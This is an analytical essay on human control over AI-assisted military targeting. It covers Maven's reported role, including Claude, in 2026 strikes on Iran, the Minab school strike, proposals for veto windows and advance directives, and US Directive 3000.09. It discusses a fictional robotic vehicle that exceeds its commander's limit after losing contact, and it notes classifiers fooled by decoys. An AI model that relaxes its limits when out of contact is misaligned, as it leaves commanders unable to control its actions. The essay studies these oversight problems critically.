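The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. Much of the planning went through the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system's role at a Palantir conference on 12 March. By his account, Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite imagery, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated plans of attack.

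Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI tools helped his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that he also said humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Cooper was speaking publicly about his own forces' systems, so his remarks are good evidence that the military used AI widely. They are much weaker evidence that the human decisions were careful, because they don't include the time spent on each target or the share of targets that people rejected.

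It is less clear how many targets came from AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is close to the number struck. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes AI as mostly helping to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed military sites usually come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades, and Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents. His sources are mostly unnamed former officers and people familiar with the campaign, so his account does not settle the disagreement.

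A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone had to approve them. Staff can prepare fixed targets years ahead, and Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites a more relevant comparison from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation. In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare proposed target lists, including checking whether each target suited the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped to cut much of this work to minutes. The comparison comes from anonymous people familiar with the Pentagon's internal review, and it doesn't show whether checks for civilians were part of the work that became faster.

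### The school in Minab

One target on the first day was a compound in Minab, in southern Iran, that the American military had listed for years as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It contained the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school compound and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Bloomberg's investigation as summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* reports that a UN fact-finding mission cited a different count, from an Iranian prosecutor, of 156 dead, including 120 pupils.

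The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. In March, American officials told reporters that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible (The New York Times, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, 2026). By July, however, the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame (AP, 2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to delay the inquiry's report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

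The site's conversion is also well documented, because much of the evidence is public. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website and had been online for years.

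An American intelligence analyst apparently noticed changes at the site in 2019, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. That database continued to list the site as military. This part of the story relies on anonymous officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry.

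Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school*. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who collect intelligence and study satellite images, and he argued that AI would probably not have made their mistake.

Bloomberg's later investigation drew on more than two dozen anonymous current and former officials. They blamed a combination of outdated intelligence, a rushed timetable, cuts to the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and too much reliance on AI. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site.

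No published evidence indicates that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself, and the wrong classification dated from years before the war. Operators can be biased towards a machine's answers, but they can also trust it to have done a check that nobody asked it to do. This may have happened here. If staff believed that the software had already looked for contradictions, they had less reason to look for any themselves.

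Palantir, which has an interest in defending its product, responded that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users can come to expect more from an AI system than its contract promises. After the strike, Palantir updated Maven so that it could re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter claimed that this had already found some anomalies. Better software might therefore have helped to save the school, though one anonymous claim is weak evidence for that.

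Military strikes can also kill the wrong people when AI isn't involved. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after the military misidentified them.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether a human had verified the target if Maven was used to identify it. But a human could have checked the target and still approved it. A reviewer would have found only a military base in the main database, even after studying it for an hour. A few minutes with recent satellite images might have been enough to notice a football pitch. As with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, a lack of information mattered more than a lack of time, although people in a hurry are less likely to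 look for more information.

### Extending meaningful human control to target lists

On 16 September 2026 the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. They spoke under their own names, unlike the officials who described the Minab inquiry. But the commission invited them as advocates and researchers, so their warning is informed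 opinion about a risk and doesn't show how anyone approved a target in Iran.

Amoroso and colleagues argue more fully for the same conclusion. They want to extend the standard of meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. One purpose of human control is to provide a fail-safe, a person who catches errors that the machine cannot. They argue that leaving the final decision to a person does not guarantee this. Time pressure, too much information and incentives from superiors can prevent her from checking anything or dissenting, reducing her approval to a formality.

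They describe three ways this happens. A list of targets is easy to see, while the reasons against a target take effort to find, and people tend to disregard what they cannot see. The software's recommendation also acts as an anchor, keeping later judgements close to it. Finally, an officer who wrongly overrides the system will answer for it personally, but can blame the software after letting a bad recommendation through.

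This last point seems to conflict with Elish's idea of moral crumple zones, in which the human operator takes the blame for the machine. Both patterns are possible, because going along with the software may be the safer choice within an armed force on an ordinary day, even though people look for a human to blame after a public disaster. An officer who thinks mostly about ordinary days will still approve the software's recommendations.

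The standard that Amoroso and colleagues propose requires decision-makers to be able to do four things:

- assess whether what the system claims to have detected is true
- form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendation
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on it
- filter the system's information and advice

The reviewer in Gaza who reportedly had 20 seconds could do almost none of this. A planner with only the main database could not have done the first for Minab, however long she took. To meet the standard, Amoroso and colleagues call for interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and training in scepticism. They would prefer a treaty but would accept national doctrine and military manuals.

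The proposal rightly tests the conditions under which a person decides, as well as whether a person decides at all. Its weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold, so an armed force could claim that 20 seconds allows a considered judgement. It may also demand too much. An officer who orders fire after a scout reports enemy soldiers over the radio often cannot verify the report either, and few people would say that she lacks control. Amoroso and colleagues could reply that she can question the scout, and that scouts do not report a hundred targets a day.

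### Whether faster analysis gives people more time

Defenders of these systems reply that people still decide, and that software which does the analysis faster leaves them more time for judgement. Amoroso and colleagues examine this reply in the case of nuclear early warning. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, so software that recognised a launch sooner could give leaders precious extra minutes. But the leaders would also have to check the software:

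extra time for judgement = time saved on analysis − extra time spent checking the software

Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons why the checking could use up the savings. A system with high average accuracy can still raise a rare false alarm. AI sometimes makes mistakes that no person would make. Its reasoning is also often opaque, so finding out why it raised an alarm takes time.

They don't estimate either quantity, so their argument shows only that the gain is not guaranteed. Leaders would also have to check a warning from an ordinary radar, so only the extra checking that AI requires counts against it. In bombing campaigns, that extra checking could be considerable. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less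 than 30% of the time. The software may have improved since.

Outside nuclear warning, more depends on how commanders use the time they save. Suppose a staff has four hours to prepare 40 targets. Analysis by hand takes three hours, which leaves 90 seconds to judge each target. Software cuts the analysis to ten minutes. Even if checking its output takes an extra hour, the staff now has more than four minutes per target, and the defenders are right. But if the commander asks for 1,000 targets in the same four hours and the staff skips the extra checking, they have about 14 seconds per target.

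The reports from Gaza and Iran look more like the second outcome. The sources in Gaza describe superiors who rewarded output. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed the compressed timetable on the administration's order for an overwhelming assault. The software probably made that order easier to carry out. These accounts are anonymous, and the Israeli military disputes those about Gaza, so they do not prove that faster software generally leads to hastier approval.

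A commander can have good reasons to use the time saved to strike sooner. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away while somebody examines it for another five minutes, and people may die as a result. The case for speed is much weaker when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. Delaying the strike on Minab to check the images again might have lost some surprise, but the building would still have been there the next day.

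## Proposals for making an override effective

Patriot crews in 2003 had too little information, reviewers in Gaza reportedly spent too little time on each target, and students in experiments followed a computer's wrong recommendation. No single change would prevent all of these failures. Some proposals would stop machines from attacking unless vetoed wherever they might hit people. Others would keep the veto but give the operator more time, fewer targets and better displays, or would rely more on decisions people make before switching the weapon on.

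### Requiring approval where people may be hit

If a weapon needs approval, no attack goes ahead just because the operator is late, distracted or cut off. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, would make approval or something stricter the rule for nearly all weapons. Their "differentiated" model starts from three roles that a person must fill for control to be meaningful:

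- as a fail-safe, she stops a malfunctioning weapon from killing civilians
- as the bearer of accountability, she is close enough to the decision for a court to hold her responsible if the attack is a crime
- as a moral agent, she makes the decisions that affect the life, body or property of the people attacked, including enemy soldiers

There is a case for a fail-safe even if an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, because it could still make some that a person would easily catch. In tests, image classifiers have mistaken turtles for rifles and school buses for ostriches.

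Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, including whether it learns, loiters or belongs to a swarm. The "then" part specifies which of Sharkey's five levels of human control is required.

| Use of the weapon | Least human control allowed |
|---|---|
| Any use that states have not agreed to exempt | A person chooses the target (level 1 or 2) |
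| Attacks on targets that people chose at the planning stage | A person approves (level 3) |
| Attacks on people or crewed objects where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas | A person approves (level 3) |
| Purely defensive use against uncrewed objects | A person can veto (level 4) |

The model normally rules out level 5, and every exemption needs international agreement. This requirement stops a government from claiming that a new kind of weapon falls outside the rules, but a few stubborn governments could block a sensible exemption.

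The default is stricter than approval because a person has to choose the target, not just confirm the program's choice. This may add little when software suggests the options. The students in the Tomahawk experiment also chose from a list, and the computer's top-ranked option still misled them. Designers might have to leave the options unranked, which would make choosing slower.

The exemption for defence depends on the machine correctly identifying whether anyone is on board its target, which Patriot failed to do in 2003. But Amoroso and Tamburrini's sample rule allows human control to be limited to a veto only if the surroundings are also "sufficiently structured", meaning orderly enough for the weapon to handle. A sky with 41,000 friendly flights in a month would probably not qualify, so a strict reading of the rule might have kept Patriot out of automatic mode.

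The model's main drawback is that it slows attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini see this as partly an advantage, because keeping war at the pace of human reactions makes opposing machines less likely to start a conflict by accident. The delay is hardest to accept when many people attack at once. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a robotic sentry on the border with the North, can reportedly work fully autonomously. The model would require approval for each of its targets even during a mass infantry assault, when its operators would have the least time to give it.

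### Giving the operator enough time

If a weapon has only a veto, its designers can still, for example, guarantee the operator a minimum review time. When the gun on the mountain road marks one person a minute and waits 60 seconds before firing on each, 37% of the operator's reviews end too late in the simplest queueing model. If the 60 seconds started only when she began the review, time in the queue would not use any of it up, and the share of late reviews would fall to about 14%. The gun could not attack anyone she had not begun to review, which would make the veto similar to a requirement for approval. But it would still fire if she began a review and then looked away or could not make up her mind.

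Designers could also make the gun wait longer or give each operator fewer guns. The table shows the share of reviews that end too late in the same model. Here each gun marks someone every ten minutes on average, and the wait starts when the gun marks them.

| Guns per operator | Gun waits 1 minute | Gun waits 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 22% | 1% |
| 10 | 37% | 5% |

With a one-minute veto window, even an operator supervising one gun responds too late 15% of the time, so limiting the number of guns per operator cannot make up for a short window. These figures come from a simple model, not trials.

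To cope with sudden surges, designers could cap the number of simultaneous engagements. With 30-second reviews and a 60-second wait, the gun should never have more than two people marked at once. If six people appeared together, the gun would mark two of them and add another each time the operator finished a review. She would review all six in three minutes, each within 60 seconds of being marked. But if all six were attackers, the last would have three minutes to reach the soldiers behind the gun, instead of the one minute he would have without the cap.

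A safe halt would make the gun hold fire if the queue grew too long or the link to the operator failed. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a related rule in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. If a weapon could not complete an attack within the time its commander and operator intended, it had to break it off or ask for further human input.

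An enemy who knows about the halt can trigger it by jamming the link or sending enough decoys to fill the queue. This would leave the soldiers on the mountain road to defend themselves, while a warship under missile attack could sink. A halt is therefore easier to justify for weapons that attack people than for those that shoot down missiles, which fits the differentiated model.

### Displays and drills

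More time will not help operators who cannot tell what the gun has marked as a target. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examines the screens and controls through which people supervise weapons. It draws on interviews with eight experts and lessons from automated vehicles. Puscas concludes that an interface can give operators effective control only if it helps them achieve their goals and they have enough training to use it. Both conditions get harder to meet as weapons become more autonomous, because their interfaces become more complicated. If a weapon keeps learning after delivery, its operators also need further training to keep their expectations of it accurate.

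Puscas thinks displays explaining how the software reached its conclusion can reduce misplaced trust and distrust, but she warns that they also add complications that can weaken human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require weapons to give reasons that their operators can understand, but in an earlier article, *Filling the Empty Box*, they acknowledged that this is difficult with current machine learning.

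Showing how uncertain the machine is would be simpler than explaining its reasoning, but a confidence figure can mislead. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The figure describes how well the image fits the software's model, not necessarily what is there, and the enemy may have put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool the sensor. The operator therefore needs the camera picture as well as the percentage.

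Devitt also cites research suggesting that commanders may take longer to decide when they see how uncertain a risk is. An operator with only a veto may still be hesitating when the gun fires, so a display that shows doubt could lead to more mistaken attacks. Designers could avoid this by making the gun wait longer, or hold fire, whenever its confidence is low. This would not help with the cardboard wheels, because the software's confidence would be high even though it was wrong. According to the research Devitt cites, training people to handle uncertain information when they are not under pressure may help them decide faster later.

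Drills with planted errors would let an armed force measure how often each operator catches a mistake. From time to time, the system would show the operator a false target that the gun could not fire at, such as a recorded image of a man with a shovel. The force could score the response because it would know the target was false. When a real symbol disappears from a screen, it seldom knows whether the operator was right.

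Measuring accurately how often an operator misses errors would take many drills. An operator who misses 10% of errors would still catch 30 planted errors in a row about 4% of the time. Planted cases also take up her time. One every ten minutes would raise the share of late reviews on the mountain road from 37% to about 41%, and she might veto more justified attacks if she came to expect errors. The support for such drills is indirect. Hawley reports that Patriot crews still made errors when tests departed from the script, which suggests that the planted errors would have to be varied and unexpected.

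### When an operator should override

An operator also has to know when to use the veto. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a "Weapon B" whose operator has very little time to stop it, and ask whether a human really controls it. In a more complicated version, the weapon has gone beyond the targets people first chose for it, but it is fighting an enemy's autonomous weapon that will not stop. The operator would have to weigh the danger of letting Weapon B continue against the danger of leaving her own side undefended. Firlej and Taeihagh found no specific guidance for such cases in the public American documents they studied, dated 2012 to 2018, though rules of engagement, which are often secret, may contain some.

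Guidance could take the form of a threshold. If A is the harm of letting a mistaken attack go ahead and V is the harm of stopping a justified one, the operator should veto an attack when

chance that the attack is mistaken > V ÷ (V + A)

If a mistaken attack is nine times as bad as a mistaken veto, the operator should stop any attack that has more than a 10% chance of being mistaken. Without such guidance, she may think that she has to be sure an attack is mistaken before she intervenes. When Weapon B faces an enemy that will not stop, a mistaken veto is much worse (V is higher), so she should tolerate more doubt about the target. The threshold covers only mistakes, so to leave room for mercy, commanders would also have to tell operators that they may sometimes spare a lawful target.

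Forcing a weapon to attack needs stricter rules than stopping it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, designed software called a responsibility advisor with this in mind. Arkin, a roboticist, argues that machines could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. His weapon fires only if no legal prohibition applies and the rules of the mission oblige it to fire. Before the mission, the operator goes through several steps:

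1. She confirms her training and accepts any changes to the weapon's prohibitions since then.
2. She reads each rule that obliges the weapon to use lethal force, with its justification, and ticks a box to accept it.
3. She reads what expert ethicists concluded about similar missions in the past.
4. She gives the final authorisation.

During the mission, the operator has two overrides. One stops the weapon from firing, and Arkin compared it to "a big red button that says 'don't shoot'" in an interview with Communications of the ACM. The other lets her insist on an attack the weapon has refused, but only if she explicitly accepts responsibility for the attack.

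Arkin and colleagues justify the second override with Walzer's view that leaders may break the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", and must then bear the guilt. They want the machine to follow the law strictly and people to make any decision to break it. But accepting responsibility would not make an unlawful attack lawful, and a commander who believes that a catastrophe is imminent will probably accept that responsibility readily. Requiring operators to accept responsibility may do more good in ordinary cases, where an angry or hurried operator has to stop and consider why the weapon blocked the attack.

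This design could also weaken the incentive Amoroso and colleagues describe for operators to go along with software because they can blame it. An operator who had accepted responsibility for the weapon's rules before the mission would find it harder to blame the weapon. But if she ticked the boxes without understanding the rules, the record could make her the moral crumple zone for faults in the software. Devitt worries about grave decisions turning into a box-ticking ritual, and a long list of rules just before a mission makes that more likely.

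Arkin and colleagues built a prototype and demonstrated it on a military scenario. This shows that the software can prompt operators to accept responsibility, but not that operators who accept it make better decisions.

### Deciding before the weapon is switched on

Commanders can reduce the number of mistakes that reach the operator by limiting what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. A 2020 report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross combines such limits with human supervision during use. The limits also make supervision easier. If commanders switched on the mountain guns only during a curfew and this halved the number of people marked, the share of late reviews would fall from 37% to 22%. However, the guns would not work at other times, and an enemy who learned the schedule could avoid them.

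Some writers think that limits on a weapon's operation can achieve much of what an override would. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this "boxed autonomy" and consider it insufficient unless the limits are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets. Missiles fired together at one particular line of tanks would meet this condition, but the British Brimstone missile would not when it searches for targets inside an area chosen by its operator. An earlier version of Brimstone could work only in this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, where the war was fought among civilians. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

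In *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, McFarland (2022) argues from the duty of precautions that the people responsible for an attack need enough information about it and enough ability to affect the weapon as circumstances change. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that weapons may have to run at human speed.

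Devitt is more hopeful about decisions made in advance. She proposes an "advance control directive" for machines that act too fast for people to follow, act so slowly that people stop paying attention, or operate out of contact. She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients write down which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. With help from lawyers, engineers and other experts, a commander would first rehearse with the machine in simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones. The directive would then record the permitted missions and conditions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and how the machine must log its actions for later review.

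The proposal addresses a weakness of the veto, because careful reasoning takes time that an operator seldom has. But Devitt admits that the medical model for the proposal, the advance care directive, has a poor record. Directives have helped some patients, but much evidence suggests that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change in ways that nobody planned for. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions and that its goals won't change. This makes the machine more predictable, but not the enemy or the civilians around it. Devitt does not claim that the method would justify any particular weapon.

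In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They think control assumes a person who watches and intervenes, and that relying on this person wastes the machine's speed and fails when an enemy cuts the communications link. They would rather treat the machine like a subordinate under mission command, the doctrine in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits and leaves the execution to others.

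Their example is a fictional robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. Its commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. When a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%, the vehicle asks for guidance, finds that its message has not got through, and takes the detour. The commander approves the detour afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good subordinate would show.

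This seems right for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient. A weapon that relaxed its limits whenever it lost contact would do the opposite of halting safely, and approving a killing afterwards would not help the victim. The story does not include an attack, and because it is fictional, it is not evidence that such machines would work. The useful part of the idea for weapons is that the machine should recognise when it has reached the limit of its authority and ask for approval.

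Hepworth and colleagues also argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use. Accounts of this kind spread human judgement over a weapon's whole life, from design and testing to deployment and review. Many people then have a chance to catch a fault before it kills anyone. But a long chain doesn't guarantee that anyone is accountable, because each person can say, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, that their part was small or that nobody could have foreseen the result.

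### Whether earlier judgement answers the dignity argument

People who decide early can think more carefully than an operator who has only a minute, but they know less about whom the weapon will kill. A directive for the gun on the mountain road might describe armed men who approach after dark. However long its writer spent on it, she would have judged a class of people and not the man who turned up, which is Heyns's objection to mandatory death sentences. Adding more people does not solve this, because a designer, a tester, a lawyer and a general can all judge the same class without any of them considering the man.

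Neither comparison with existing practice helps here. Unlike a patient who signs an advance care directive, a commander who signs an advance control directive decides about someone else's death. Under ordinary mission command, the subordinate who carries out the order is a person and can spare an enemy whom the commander never saw. If the subordinate is a machine, the enemy can be spared in this way only if somebody can still override it.

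A directive can include a kind of mercy. For example, its author could forbid attacks on anyone carrying a wounded comrade, even where the law would allow them. Such a rule might save more lives than occasional acts of mercy by operators, and it would apply equally to men who look nothing like the operator. But it covers only reasons that its author anticipated, and nobody would have thought to forbid attacks on a man holding up his trousers.

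Early judgement does more for dignity when it supports an override than when it replaces one. The directive could require the gun to stop and alert the operator whenever it detects something that the directive's author could not judge beforehand, such as a person who drops what he is carrying, leads a child by the hand or turns back. The gun would wait for her approval before firing, and she would have fewer people to look at and more time for each. She would still miss any reason for mercy that the gun's sensors failed to detect, unless she was watching the road herself.

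## What governments require of human override

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, sets no minimum veto window, no limit on how many weapons one operator may supervise, and no standard for what the operator must know about a target. It would allow an army to field the gun on the mountain road, with its half-second veto, if senior officials approved it. The directive replaced the original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and kept most of its wording.

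### The override in Directive 3000.09

Both versions count supervised weapons as autonomous. The 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition, but the supervisor must still be human because the text defines an operator as a person, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) points out.

The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This lets the operator stop a weapon that has started to go wrong, but it does not guarantee a veto over each attack. An operator who stops the gun after it has killed one man carrying a shovel may still have acted before the damage became unacceptable. The operator doesn't set that limit, because the directive ties acceptable collateral damage to the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

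The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not define these levels. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting. This is reasonable, since a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than one that shoots at people near a village. But without a definition, an outsider can hardly show that half a second for judgment was inappropriate if the Pentagon disagrees.

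The requirement also covers commanders, so all the judgement could come before anyone switches the weapon on. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, recommends abandoning talk of humans in, on or out of the loop and emphasising the judgement of the people who authorise the use of force. It argues that the term "loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. This is close to Wood's view that only the policy loop matters. This approach describes the directive accurately, but it does not protect someone the commander never saw, such as the man on the road.

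Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already explained that the 2012 version contained no such requirement and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 version did not add the requirement. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The official quoted by NOTUS may have been making the much weaker claim that some person is always responsible for a weapon's use.

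The directive is more specific about controls:

- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off.
- The display must give feedback on the system's status and, since 2023, make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take.
- A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time must still break off or ask for further input, and since 2023 the same applies to the intended area.
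- If the weapon uses AI, people must be able to disengage or deactivate it when it shows "unintended behavior".

The rule about displays might have helped the officer who readied a Patriot launcher in 2003, apparently without realising that it would fire. But feedback on the weapon's status doesn't show an operator what the man is carrying. Under the directive, displays should let operators make informed decisions about targets, but its specific requirements all concern the machine.

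The power to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways is a valuable safety measure, but a gun that shoots a lawful target whom a person would have spared is working as its designers intended. The directive does not prevent an operator from stopping such an attack out of mercy, but it also does not require designers to make that possible.

### The exemption for defence under attack

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. These officials include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that the weapon accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review, and the exemption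 has grown since 2012.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any except humans | Materiel, meaning equipment |
| Defence of bases with people in them | Exempt against time-critical or saturation attacks | Same, and the weapon may be somewhere else on a network |
| Defence of crewed ships and vehicles | Exempt against time-critical or saturation attacks, if the weapon is on board | Same, and the weapon may be on a network |
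| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt, with no condition about the kind of attack |

In a time-critical attack, the supervisor has little time to veto the weapon's fire, and in a saturation attack she also has a queue of targets to review. The exemption therefore requires a supervisor in the situations where she is least likely to stop a mistake. This is defensible if she is there mainly to shut down a malfunctioning gun, and if the automatic fire is justified because it protects people in danger and no one is in the line of fire.

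The American exemption does not, on its face, require that targets have nobody on board. A fighter jet or a speedboat is equipment in the ordinary military sense, even with a crew inside. Phalanx can fire at aircraft as well as missiles, and later models also defend against helicopters and small gunboats. Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter, and would accept a veto as the sole human control only if the target has nobody on board. The argument from dignity applies to a pilot whom a machine targets as part of his aircraft.

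The 2023 addition for uncrewed vehicles weakens the first justification too. If a drone boat waits for an operator to decide whether to fire, the navy may lose the boat, but it has no crew on board to lose. When nobody's life depends on a fast response, it is hard to see why the weapon should be exempt from senior review, particularly if it might fire at a crewed boat.

An exempt weapon still has to meet the rest of the directive, including the rules on judgement, testing and displays, but it avoids review by senior officials outside the programme proposing it. The deputy secretary of defense may also waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version omits that exclusion, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of every such weapon.

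Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, which the directive calls semi-autonomous, are also exempt. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of a single target. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If they may, software decides which tanks belonged to the group the operator approved, and the directive does not require anyone to be able to call the drones back.

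The 2012 version barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 version omits this rule. The practical difference may be small, because a weapon intended to choose new targets would count as autonomous and normally need senior review. But that definition only helps officials classify a weapon, so it does not replace the old requirement for how engineers must make the machine behave when the link fails.

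### Human Rights Watch on weak supervision

Two days before the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. It counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because their supervision is so limited that they are "effectively out-of-the-loop". Heyns took much the same view in 2013.

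Human Rights Watch (2013) then compared its terms with the Pentagon's. The directive's category of autonomous weapons is wider because it includes every supervised weapon, but the two approaches treat poor supervision differently. If the mountain gun fired only at vehicles in defence of a base, and the army cut its veto window from a minute to half a second, Human Rights Watch would have a reason to move the gun into the category it wants to ban. Under the directive, the gun could remain a supervised weapon and keep its exemption.

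Human Rights Watch is closer to the evidence on this point. Experiments and accident inquiries show that an operator's usefulness depends on time, information and workload, so a rule that requires only that an override exist will miss much of what matters. The Human Rights Watch test also follows from the group's reasons for wanting a person involved. It argues that people are more reluctant to harm another human being they identify with, and half a second is too short for a supervisor to identify with anyone.

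The weakness of the test is that Human Rights Watch does not define how limited supervision must be before a weapon counts as out of the loop. It also hesitates to apply that label to the weapons that most obviously fit it. It quotes the writer Peter Singer on C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx, whose operator has half a second to override the machine and seldom wants to challenge it. Germany's MANTIS can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a shell, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the person monitoring the system could override it. Yet Human Rights Watch classes these systems as automatic, because they carry out programmed responses to incoming munitions, and recommends further study of them.

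One can defend this treatment only by giving up the idea that supervision makes the weapon acceptable. The C-RAM operator is in effect out of the loop, and the gun is tolerable because it shoots at mortar rounds. That justification has limits, because Human Rights Watch notes that debris from a successful interception can injure civilians in a populated area.

Governments can promise human involvement without promising an override. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2011 that it did not intend to develop systems that operate "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". A commander who approves a mission intervenes in that chain, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards. Human Rights Watch welcomed such statements but observed that they left governments free to change their minds.

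### The American rewrite of 2026

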